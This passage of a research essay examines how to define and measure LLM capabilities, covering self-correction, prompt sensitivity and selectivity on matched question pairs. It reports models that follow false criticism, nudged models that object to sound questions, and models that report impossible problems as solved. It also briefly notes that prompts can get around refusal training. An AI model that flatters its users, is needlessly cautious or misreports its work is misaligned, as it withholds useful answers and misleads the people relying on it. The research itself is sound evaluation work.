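Elimination can't explain that improvement, because a network of 14 points has about 4.8 million possible three-colorings and ruling one out barely narrows the search. The model improved because it got more attempts and a program stopped the process when an answer was right. Accuracy also reached 40% when GPT-4 answered the original question fifteen separate times and the program picked out any right answer. When GPT-4 had to check its own colorings, it finished with a right answer in only 1 of 100 runs. A right coloring appeared in 40 of those runs, but GPT-4 failed to identify it as correct in any of them.

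Stechly and colleagues also had the program give false criticism, naming two correctly colored points as an error. By their count, GPT-4 followed 94% of these criticisms, the same share as when the program named a real error. They don't make clear how they scored pairs that already had different colors, so the exact figure may not mean much. But the result fits Tran's finding that models adopt wrong answers from users as well as right ones.

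The planning results are less favorable to the skeptics. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 problems about stacking blocks. It solved 40 of 100 without feedback, 55 when it criticized its own plans, and 88 with feedback from an outside checker. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may explain the improvement with self-criticism. GPT-4 again judged its own work poorly, this time by being too lenient. It approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans.

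On 50 of these problems, GPT-4 reached 74% accuracy when the checker reported only whether a plan was valid, and 86% when it also identified the first error. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback made little difference. The gap is six problems, which could easily be chance, but 50 problems are too few to rule out a useful effect. The claim that the content of criticism is irrelevant therefore depends mostly on the coloring results.

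These figures are now historical. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, links successful self-correction to reliable outside feedback and to large-scale fine-tuning. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts Huang and colleagues in its title, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) presents self-criticism as a way to improve planning, where GPT-4 had struggled. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) still treated the matter as unsettled when they introduced a benchmark for it in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* The models in the more recent AISI study of computing budgets improved without being told whether their answers were right, though they used far more computation. The 2023 results therefore don't prove that current models can't correct themselves. The warning about answer keys still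 applies, because it concerns how experimenters choose which answers to challenge.

### A hint helps only a system that can use it

The best reply to the skeptic is that a hint only helps a system that can use it. No hint about carrying digits would have helped Hans add. To reason from "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" to "drive", a model has to know that washing a car requires the car, that a person on foot leaves it behind, and that driving brings it along. The user's question doesn't state any of this.

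Jo's results give the reply some support, since the model often failed even when the prompt gave the car's location. Jo also sorted the failures by type. In roughly 10% of them, the model acknowledged that the car needed to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One reply recommended walking there and then driving the car through the wash bay on arrival. In such cases, the follow-up could at most point out a conflict with something the model had already written. About 70% of the failures treated the question as only about distance, so they give no such sign that the model had recognized the requirement.

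If the model is using what the hint says, the reply shows that it can reach the answer given the hint, meaning that P(drive | *q*, *a*, *f*; *w*) is high, but not that P(drive | *q*; *w*) was ever high. In Jo's runs with an empty system prompt, the first rate was 95% and the second was 0%. A chess player who finds the winning move after hearing that there is one can clearly calculate it. But nobody tells players this during a game, and noticing that a position is worth a long look is a large part of playing well.

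The amount of work a hint leaves for the model varies by task. In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 still had to find its own mistake and redo the arithmetic. Jo's question leaves much less to do because it almost names the problem.

The reply also fails if the model merely switches its answer or agrees with the user, since it can do either without using the content of the hint. A nonsensical follow-up would help to check for this. If a model that has answered "drive" is asked "How will I get my car washed if I am driving?", it should keep its answer if it uses the content, but may change it if it reacts to the user's apparent doubt.

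Even a model that passed this test would show only what it can do with help from someone who sees the problem. Kambhampati points out that this kind of prompting has doubtful value when the person doesn't know the answer and can't check it. A user who is unsure whether to walk or drive would have no reason to ask Jo's question.

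## The view that a capability is what a model does dependably

A user who doesn't know whether to walk or drive needs the right answer on the first try. It hardly matters to that user whether the model wrongly said "walk" because it lacked the relevant knowledge or because it failed to use knowledge it had. Some researchers therefore think we should ask how often a model succeeds, and over what range of conditions, instead of whether a capability is present or absent.

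The car wash results fit this approach. When Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models the question ten times, 15 were right on some runs and wrong on others. A model that answers "drive" four times in ten is not well described as either having the capability or lacking it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, sorts problems by the probability that a model solves them. If the probability is practically zero, the problem is out of the model's reach. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the model has a stable capability, as opposed to "lucky guesses". In between, results vary a great deal across attempts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a consistent pattern of performance across groups of similar test questions. A single failure is therefore "an observation rather than a diagnosis", and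 so is a single success after a follow-up prompt.

### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Two philosophers, Harding and Sharadin, work out a detailed definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin by rejecting the crudest test, which credits a model with an ability if it answers one question correctly, because a model can pass it by luck. In their example, a program that picks every token at random has some chance of answering any question correctly, but almost nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. A success should therefore count only as part of a reliable pattern.

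Harding and Sharadin also accept the distinction between competence and performance. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a badly lit room. Together, these two points suggest that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning use this definition, but they reject it because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. The vase expert might be sorting vases by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a model told to output 57 whatever the question is would answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

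Their own definition excludes such cases. Given a model *M*, a task φ and a fixed way of testing φ, *M* is able to do φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, *M* reliably succeeds at φ across the test questions when its output is best explained by its being directed at φ.

The background conditions include the prompt, the temperature and anything else that can vary while the weights stay the same. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the if-clause, without implying that a model has intentions. They suggest testing for it by checking that the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same otherwise. A model that is adding should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, but the same answer if "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that was told to output 57 fails this test because it would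 still output 57 if 23 became 24.

To apply the definition, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the test for trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

Under this definition, a model that is right only after a follow-up can still have the capability, because the definition requires success under some conditions, and those can include a follow-up. Suppose a model always gets errands like the car wash wrong at first and always recovers when the user writes "Check that your plan is feasible." It could qualify as able to plan errands. Since its weights don't change during the conversation, it would have had that ability even when it gave the wrong answer.

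Jo's follow-up is a harder case than a general reminder, which works for any errand. "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" fits only one, so someone who already sees the problem has to write a new version for each question. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to find the best prompt for each model, but they recognize the risk of "gerrymandered" conditions, such as a prompt that lets the model succeed by repeating what the user told it. To exclude such conditions, they rely on the test for whether a model is trying. An evaluator could change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash and then ask, "How will I get my gift card if I am walking?" A model that is working out what the errand requires should keep recommending a walk.

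The test is less helpful with the first answer. In most of the failures in Jo's first experiment, the model treated the question as one about distance only. Its answer of "walk" would presumably have changed if the car wash had been five kilometers away, but not if the errand hadn't required a car. That looks like an output directed at a different task, so an evaluator following the procedure would discard it and not count the failure against the ability. But someone could equally say that noticing the car is the task, and that the model tried and failed. An answer that ignores the car fails the behavioral test either way. Harding and Sharadin concede that behavior can't always determine the best explanation of an output and that researchers may have to look inside the model. They also advise caution about crediting a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions.

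### A definition that requires robustness to wording

In a paper on transferring skills between models, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard than Harding and Sharadin, who require a model to do well in only one set of conditions. Balasubramanian and colleagues score a behavior and average the score over a range of questions and prompts. The capability is present if the average is significantly above a baseline and is "robust to minor semantic perturbations" of the questions and prompts. They call a capability latent if prompting, or intervening on the model's internal activations, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

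A model that is right only after a nudge would normally have a latent capability in this sense, but not a present one. Whether the capability counts as present depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. Across Jo's six system prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right first answer in 62 of 120 runs, or 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two options. It was right in 56 of 60 runs with the three prompts that contained the STAR framework, and in 6 of 60 with the other three. These prompts differ by more than minor changes, so the evaluator can't use the robustness requirement to decide which of them to include.

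An experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues shows why it can be useful to separate latent from absent capabilities. They gave grade-school math problems to two sizes of the Gemma 2 model, first asking for only the final answer and then encouraging step-by-step reasoning. The larger model's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 66.6%, while the smaller's rose only from 5.8% to 13.3%. An evaluator could not have predicted from the low initial scores which model would benefit more.

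Balasubramanian and colleagues include robustness in their definition of a capability, but they call their own definitions "functionally incomplete". Adding a pattern of activity taken from a smaller model improved a larger model's mathematics more than step-by-step prompting did. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model from 61.1% to 71.3%. They now suspect that it is better to classify a capability by how well researchers can isolate it inside a model than by how stable it is across prompts.

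### Right once, or right every time

Two common measures describe performance over repeated attempts. Pass@k, which Chen and colleagues popularized in 2021, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ.

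Gemini 2.5 Pro chose driving in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. If its true rate is 40%, five new attempts would include at least one "drive" 92% of the time, but all five would be "drive" only 1% of the time. A high pass@k may be weak evidence of capability when there are few options, since tossing a coin between "walk" and "drive" gives a pass@5 of 97%.

Researchers usually calculate both measures by resampling, or asking the same question again from a clean start. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues reworded the question instead. Their best-case accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and their strict accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every wording. They take the first as a measure of latent capability and the second as a measure of reliable capability.

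In October, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, replaced this pair with a single quantity for each question. The accessibility *A* of a question is the probability that the model answers it correctly in a wording drawn at random from the reasonable ways of asking it. In practice, they estimate *A* as the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. Two measures for a whole set of questions follow from it:

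- Access@k is the mean of 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success in *k* randomly chosen wordings.
- Reliable@k is the mean of *A*ᵏ, the chance of success in all *k*.

Suppose model X has *A* = 0.6 on every question, while model Y has *A* = 1 on 60% of the questions and *A* = 0 on the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 0.6.

| *k* | Access@k, model X | Access@k, model Y | Reliable@k, model X | Reliable@k, model Y |
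|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

X is the better choice for someone who can recognize a right answer and keep asking, while Y is better for someone who has to accept the first answer to every version of a question. If a user reworded each question that the model got wrong, X would correct itself 60% of the time and Y never would. A correction is therefore a sign of inconsistency as well as ability. When a follow-up only rewords the question, the right answer shows that *A* is above 0, and the earlier wrong answer shows that it is below 1.

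Real models can differ in the same way. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly identical mean accessibility, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. Faghih and colleagues found that the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 closely matched pairs. Most reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs.

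### How often the wording decides the outcome

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers caused by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. Measuring it requires equivalent rewordings. In the July study, Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write them, with cues such as reordering the clauses or adopting a formal tone, and discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version had the same meaning, and a second model checked that the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic procedure on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

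The study tested 13 models, none of them a current leading model, on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling so that its effects couldn't be mistaken for effects of wording. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points when the wording changed, but answers to individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote across all wordings. Yet the majority result (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the original one for 23% of the questions, with gains on some canceling out losses on others.

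In some cases, best-case accuracy was about 30 points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues argue that the extra correct answers reveal real knowledge, because a model is very unlikely to guess the answer to an open question. A model that didn't know the capital of France, for instance, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

A model that lacks an answer may still have narrowed it down to a few candidates. Suppose there are three, including the right one, and each new wording in effect makes the model pick one at random. Over eight wordings, it would give the right answer at least once 96% of the time. Best-case accuracy would then count the model as having an answer that it had only partly worked out.

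Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write several rewordings of a factual question before answering it, to try to recover latent knowledge. Six of the seven gave more right answers, but all six also attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%. For GPT-4.1, that share rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. Much of the apparent recovery seems to have come from the models guessing more often.

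The October study was larger, with six benchmarks and 18 to 21 models on each. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini checked the rewordings, so the model that wrote them no longer checked its own output. People agreed with the procedure on 97 to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Faghih and colleagues kept only questions with at least five valid wordings. The table gives the median model's result as a percentage of questions. Each figure is a separate median, so differences between columns are only approximate.

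| Benchmark | Right in every wording | Right in original wording | Right in at least one wording | Outcome depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 18.5 | 49.3 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.1 | 70.6 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 68.9 | 84.0 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 58.2 | 74.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 77.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
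| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

The low figure for SimpleQA doesn't indicate dependable success, because the models got most of its questions wrong in every wording. On TruthfulQA, the median model can answer about four times as many questions if capability means success in at least one wording as it can if capability means success in every wording.

Rewording a question often turned a wrong answer into a right one, without any hint or sign of doubt from a user. When the median model first got a GSM8K question wrong, it answered correctly in at least one other wording 64% of the time. But it answered correctly in a majority of wordings only 28% of the time, so a correction usually didn't mean that the first failure had been a fluke. Rewording also turned right answers into wrong ones. When the median model first got a TruthfulQA question right, it answered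 incorrectly in at least one other wording 65% of the time.

Faulty rewordings might explain part of this, because a single one can keep a question out of the "every wording" column. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of pairs. If all of those pairs were faulty and the faults were spread at random, 13 to 15% of questions with six or seven rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording. That is not far below the 19.7% whose outcome depended on wording, although a slightly faulty rewording may still have the same answer. Faulty rewordings can't account for the 55% on TruthfulQA, where people disagreed on only 2.0% of pairs. In the July study, stricter checking of the GSM8K rewordings also did not change the overall pattern.

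A model that answers a question correctly in seven out of seven tested wordings could still fail on about a third of all reasonable wordings, at the usual 95% confidence level. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that testing more wordings can move a question out of the "reliable" group but never into it.

They also checked whether rewording a question affects correctness more than chance does. Four models answered 402 questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings each, with five samples of every wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it got only about 1% of the questions right, so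 its correctness could vary little.

Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeating a single wording therefore tends to understate what a model can do and overstate how dependably it does it. The five models that passed all ten of Wunderlich's repeated runs were dependable on that one wording, but a user who phrases things differently would need them to be dependable on other wordings too.

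Extra reasoning doesn't always make a model more dependable. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of six Qwen 3 models, the average share of MMLU questions that the models answered correctly in at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, but the share answered correctly in every wording fell from 51.6% to 40.6%. On GSM8K, both shares rose.

### The same instructions inside a longer prompt

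Faghih and colleagues kept the system prompt fixed and varied the question. In the March follow-up to the car wash experiment, Jo kept the question fixed and varied the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the STAR framework was in a ten-line prompt, but in only 0 or 6 of 20 trials, depending on the user profile, when the framework was inside InterviewMate's much longer prompt.

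The two long prompts differed only in the profile of the job candidate the model was playing. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, so career details unrelated to cars may have affected the answer.

Jo also searched the replies for any statement that the car had to be at the car wash. All 100 replies to the short prompt contained one, but only 7 of the 20 replies to the better of the two long prompts did. Six of those 20 replies passed by recommending driving, and the search found the requirement in only two of the six. In the other four, the model may have reached "drive" for some unrelated reason, which is the kind of coincidence that worries Harding and Sharadin. The score of 6 out of 20 may therefore overstate the model's capability.

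Besides the instructions to answer first, Jo suggests that the framework competed with the rest of the prompt for the model's attention. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Jo didn't remove the answer-first lines, move the framework or try prompts of intermediate length. The experiment does show that the long prompt as a whole undid a method that had worked perfectly by itself, at least for this one question.

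This result counts differently under each definition. For Harding and Sharadin, reliable success with the short prompt could be enough for a general ability if it extended to other errands. They also allow for abilities specific to a deployment, the setting in which people use a model, and Sonnet 4.6 lacked the ability inside InterviewMate. For Balasubramanian and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the range of prompts includes long ones. Faghih and colleagues define accessibility for a fixed system prompt, so the model's value of *A* would differ between the short and long prompts.

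A success rate therefore needs a description of the conditions it was measured under. A perfect score in 100 trials makes it unlikely that the model fails more than about 3% of the time with that exact prompt and question, but it doesn't support any estimate for a different prompt. Similarly, a correction in a plain chat window is weak evidence that the same model would make it in a product that adds pages of instructions.

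### When one success is enough

One objection to requiring dependable success is that a dangerous capability may need to work only once. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 1% of its attempts. By most standards of dependability it lacks this capability, but an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Evaluators who worry about the elicitation gap would not want to report that such a model lacked the capability.

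Harding and Sharadin anticipate this objection. They note that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, because for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, success in any situation may be a concern. Faghih and colleagues recommend Access@k when failures are easy to detect and retry, for example because a program or a person checks the output. They recommend Reliable@k when failures may go unnoticed or when the output feeds automatically into later steps. A system with a 1% failure rate that handles 300 cases unattended has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake.

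By this rule, the danger depends partly on whether the attacker can recognize a success. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether the attack worked, but a person without training in chemistry may not be able to tell which one of a hundred procedures is correct, and testing them all could be slow or deadly.

Refusals complicate the matter further, because a model trained not to produce hate speech may have a success rate near zero in ordinary tests. Harding and Sharadin think such training mostly leaves the ability intact and makes the model less likely to try, since a suitable prompt can often get around the training. They admit that their definition has trouble with a model that would never try under any prompt. Most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. As a possible repair, they suggest asking whether some action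 available to the model would lead to success.

A model's success rates under stated conditions are facts about the model. The purposes of the person asking affect only how high a rate has to be before people call it a capability. This answers a critic who might object that what a model can do should be a fact about the model and should not change with those purposes. In Jo's first experiment, with an empty system prompt, the rate was 0 out of 20 before the follow-up and 19 out of 20 after it. Someone who thinks a capability is what a model does dependably can report both rates and decline to say which is the model's "real" capability.

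That doesn't explain the jump from one number to the other. Two models can both have a success rate near zero for different reasons, as the two sizes of Gemma 2 did before Balasubramanian and colleagues encouraged them to reason step by step. A developer deciding whether to rewrite the prompt or retrain the model needs to know which reason applies, and can't learn that from the success rate on the original question.

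## Did the follow-up give the answer away?

Jo's follow-up question may have given Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of what it needed to switch from "walk" to "drive". To find out, researchers have to vary the content of the added text and measure how much of the gain remains. They also have to check why a model now answers "drive", because it can give that answer without taking the car into account. Jo found that facts about the user helped less than a reasoning framework, but that experiment used a single question whose right answer was always "drive".

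Li and colleagues deal with both problems in the current version of *The Model Says Walk*. They gave ten models pairs of almost identical questions with opposite right answers.

### Pairs of questions that differ in one fact

In one version of each question, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer. In the other, a small edit removes the requirement, so the tempting answer becomes the right one. For example, one edit replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. The goal, the options and the format stay the same, and the two versions differ in length by at most two words.

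Li and colleagues were this strict because of their earlier set of questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark. In one of its pairs, the first question was about getting a car washed before a road trip, and the second was about picking up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. A model might answer these differently for reasons unrelated to where the car has to be. When they checked 100 of the old pairs against the new limits on length and similarity, only four passed.

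Five people then rated each version of the new pairs, and nobody rated two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario stayed in only if at least four of the five raters chose one option when the requirement applied and at least four chose the other when it didn't. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. Some failed because the "right" answer was open to argument. For example, one depended on the assumption that a jewelry store wouldn't replace a watch battery, but many do.

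In July 2026, each model answered every version seven times, with an empty system prompt and two options to choose from.

### Selectivity

Call the option that the requirement forces, such as driving to the car wash, the cautious option, and call the tempting alternative the shortcut. Let *p*A be the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the requirement applies, and *p*R the share that choose it when the requirement is gone. Selectivity is the difference:

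*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A model that always says "drive" has a *p*A of 1, so it gets a perfect score on the car wash question and on any other question where driving is right. But its *p*R is also 1, so its selectivity is 0. A model that answers at random also has a selectivity of 0. Selectivity reaches 1 only if the model's choice changes every time the deciding fact changes.

A general lean toward caution doesn't change *S*. Suppose a model takes the requirement into account in a share *r* of cases and gets those right. In the rest, it picks the cautious option with probability *b*, whatever the facts are. Then *p*A = *r* + (1 − *r*)*b* and *p*R = (1 − *r*)*b*, so *S* = *r*. The lean does raise *p*A, which is all that a test without partner questions can measure.

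The table gives the results for eight of the ten models and for the human raters. *S* comes from the unrounded rates.

| Who answered | *p*A (requirement applies) | *p*R (requirement removed) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
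| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also chose the cautious option 18% of the time when nothing called for it. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-OSS-120B when the requirement applied but had lower selectivity. GPT-5.4's rates match what would be expected from a model that uses the requirement 61% of the time and otherwise picks the cautious option nearly 80% of the time.

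All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed the requirement. Going by its most frequent answers, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in both versions of 29 scenarios, chose the shortcut in both versions of eight, and switched correctly in the other 63. Every model except Llama 4 Scout switched correctly in most scenarios, so most of their right answers seem to depend on the deciding fact. But a single right answer to a question like the car wash is weaker evidence that the model noticed the requirement than it appears.

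The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro's tiny lead over the raters therefore means little.

The car wash question belongs to the group with the lowest scores, the 16 scenarios in which something has to be present at the destination. Average *p*A was 0.73 in this group and at least 0.92 in each of the four others. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 on these scenarios and 1.00 on all the rest. Not every model has this weakness, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on the same 16 scenarios.

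Knowing the intended answer can also mislead a grader. In a side test, GPT-5.4 graded 120 replies to questions whose requirement had been removed. When its instructions still described the original requirement, it agreed with a simple text-matching program on only 25 replies. With neutral instructions, it agreed on all 120. A person who already knows that the car matters could make the same mistake when reading a transcript.

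### Stating the missing fact

Li and colleagues measured how much a model gains from being told the missing fact by adding a clause that stated it, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The clause never named the right action. But any extra clause makes a prompt longer and might draw attention to the couch, so they also wrote an irrelevant clause for each scenario that matched the first in length, grammar and position. The table gives *p*A for six of the models.

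| Model | No added clause | Irrelevant clause | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Stating the missing fact raised *p*A by up to 0.16, and the models that had missed the most requirements gained the most. It removed about five-sixths of Llama 4 Scout's errors. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on the prompt's content, which should matter little if a prompt only had to remove an obstacle.

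That doesn't settle what the model lacked. Nobody doubts that Llama 4 Scout could say that couches are heavy if asked, so defenders of the "all along" view and skeptics can disagree about the clause just as they do about Jo's question.

Li and colleagues once agreed with the defenders. On the project page for their first version, they wrote of a similar result that "the knowledge is present; the bottleneck is inference". In that version, a hint raised the share of questions that models answered correctly in all ten tries from 59.2% to 74.5%, but they didn't test an irrelevant hint for comparison. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers that includes errands like the car wash, likewise attributes failures to knowledge that models have but don't activate. It scores each brainteaser without a partner question, so it can't distinguish a model that activates the knowledge from one that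 leans toward the unusual answer.

Other researchers have varied how much they tell a model about an answer they ask it to revise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers. In one answer, they cut a condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked models to improve the answers with or without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. A second test used negative feedback that real users had given in conversations. Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89%, though human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic grading in that test.

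For a strong model, then, most of the gain came from inviting it to improve its answer, which favors the "all along" view. But Gemini 3 Flash had itself planted the errors in the first test, which may have made them easier for it to find. A model may have more trouble seeing mistakes it made while trying to answer.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, compared hints with a follow-up closer to ordinary conversation, which only stated that the previous answer was incorrect and asked the model to answer again. This follow-up produced small, inconsistent gains, which the study attributes partly to incidental changes of answer, especially on questions with two options.

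İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested small programming models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. İşcan showed the models a failed program with either facts from running it or, as a placebo, the same number of generic bullet points. The facts led to 26 successful repairs and the placebo to 11. The advantage reversed in a small separate sample, so it may not hold elsewhere.

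Jo's question about getting the car washed is a leading follow-up, so it contains the kind of content that changed the results in these experiments. That makes it unsafe to treat the question as equivalent to "Are you sure?".

### Prompts that make models too suspicious

A follow-up can also ask a model to be more careful without telling it anything about the errand. Li and colleagues tested three such instructions, placed before the question. These asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. They tried each instruction on four models and preregistered all 12 comparisons, meaning that they fixed their analysis before collecting the data. After correction for the number of tests, selectivity improved in only one comparison, where breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's *S* by 0.04.

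A fourth, more pointed instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was absent, and to check whether the answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1's *p*A barely changed, but its *p*R rose by 0.31, from 0.12 to about 0.43. The model had begun to act on requirements that weren't there. Anyone who tested this prompt only on questions like the car wash would have missed this problem. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar but smaller effect (0.07), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed little or none.

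Splitting the results this way also changed the meaning of an older finding. The first version of the paper reported that an instruction to list conditions improved Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the earlier benchmark, and presented this as a partial remedy for overlooked requirements. The current version reports that, with the instruction, the share of questions Llama answered correctly in all ten tries fell from 66.9% to 57.0% where a requirement applied and rose from 28.4% to 58.2% where it had been removed. GPT-5.4 improved on both types of question, by 10.6 and 12.1 points, so such instructions can help.

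*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) gives the clearest example of a nudge applied where nothing is wrong. The questions came from a Reddit forum, and half of them rested on a false assumption. Llama 3.1 8B normally challenged none of them. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions with a false assumption and 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% and 78%, respectively. By the measure used above, selectivity was 0.17 for Llama and −0.02 for Qwen.

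Wagner writes that "the instruction moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge." In one case, Llama objected to a sound question by claiming that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. When Llama was right to object, an automatic check matched only 53% of its explicit objections to the known correction, although the check missed some valid paraphrases. A model can therefore abandon a bad premise but give the wrong reason for doing so.

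*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a prompt that made a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, worse at handling both answerable and contradictory questions. The prompt told the model to decide whether to answer each question, ask for more information or reject it. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. These results come from only one prompt and one model.

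Models aren't always this indiscriminate. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether they volunteer criticism of flawed premises in requests for recommendations. On 400 matched pairs, 11 models wrongly criticized 0.55% of the valid requests and caught 49.45% of the flawed ones. Wagner's models were small and were told to look for errors, and either difference might explain their many false alarms. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) recommends testing any new answer format on both the sound and the flawed version of a problem, because a format that leads models to reject more problems can also lead them to solve fewer.

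### What the salience-bias study leaves open

The July 2026 study by Wu and colleagues makes the strongest claim that models already have the knowledge they fail to use. They call the problem salience bias, in which conspicuous details such as prices and distances lead a model to calculate before checking whether the task is possible. They conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

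Their main evidence is a retest of replies in which a model noticed the impossibility but helped anyway. The second column of the table gives the share of all 1,145 items that produced such a reply. The table also gives the percentage of these replies that became clean refusals under each of the three prompts.

| Model | Share of items retested | "May be impossible" | "This is a trap" | Bare claim |
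|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 42.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 60.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 |

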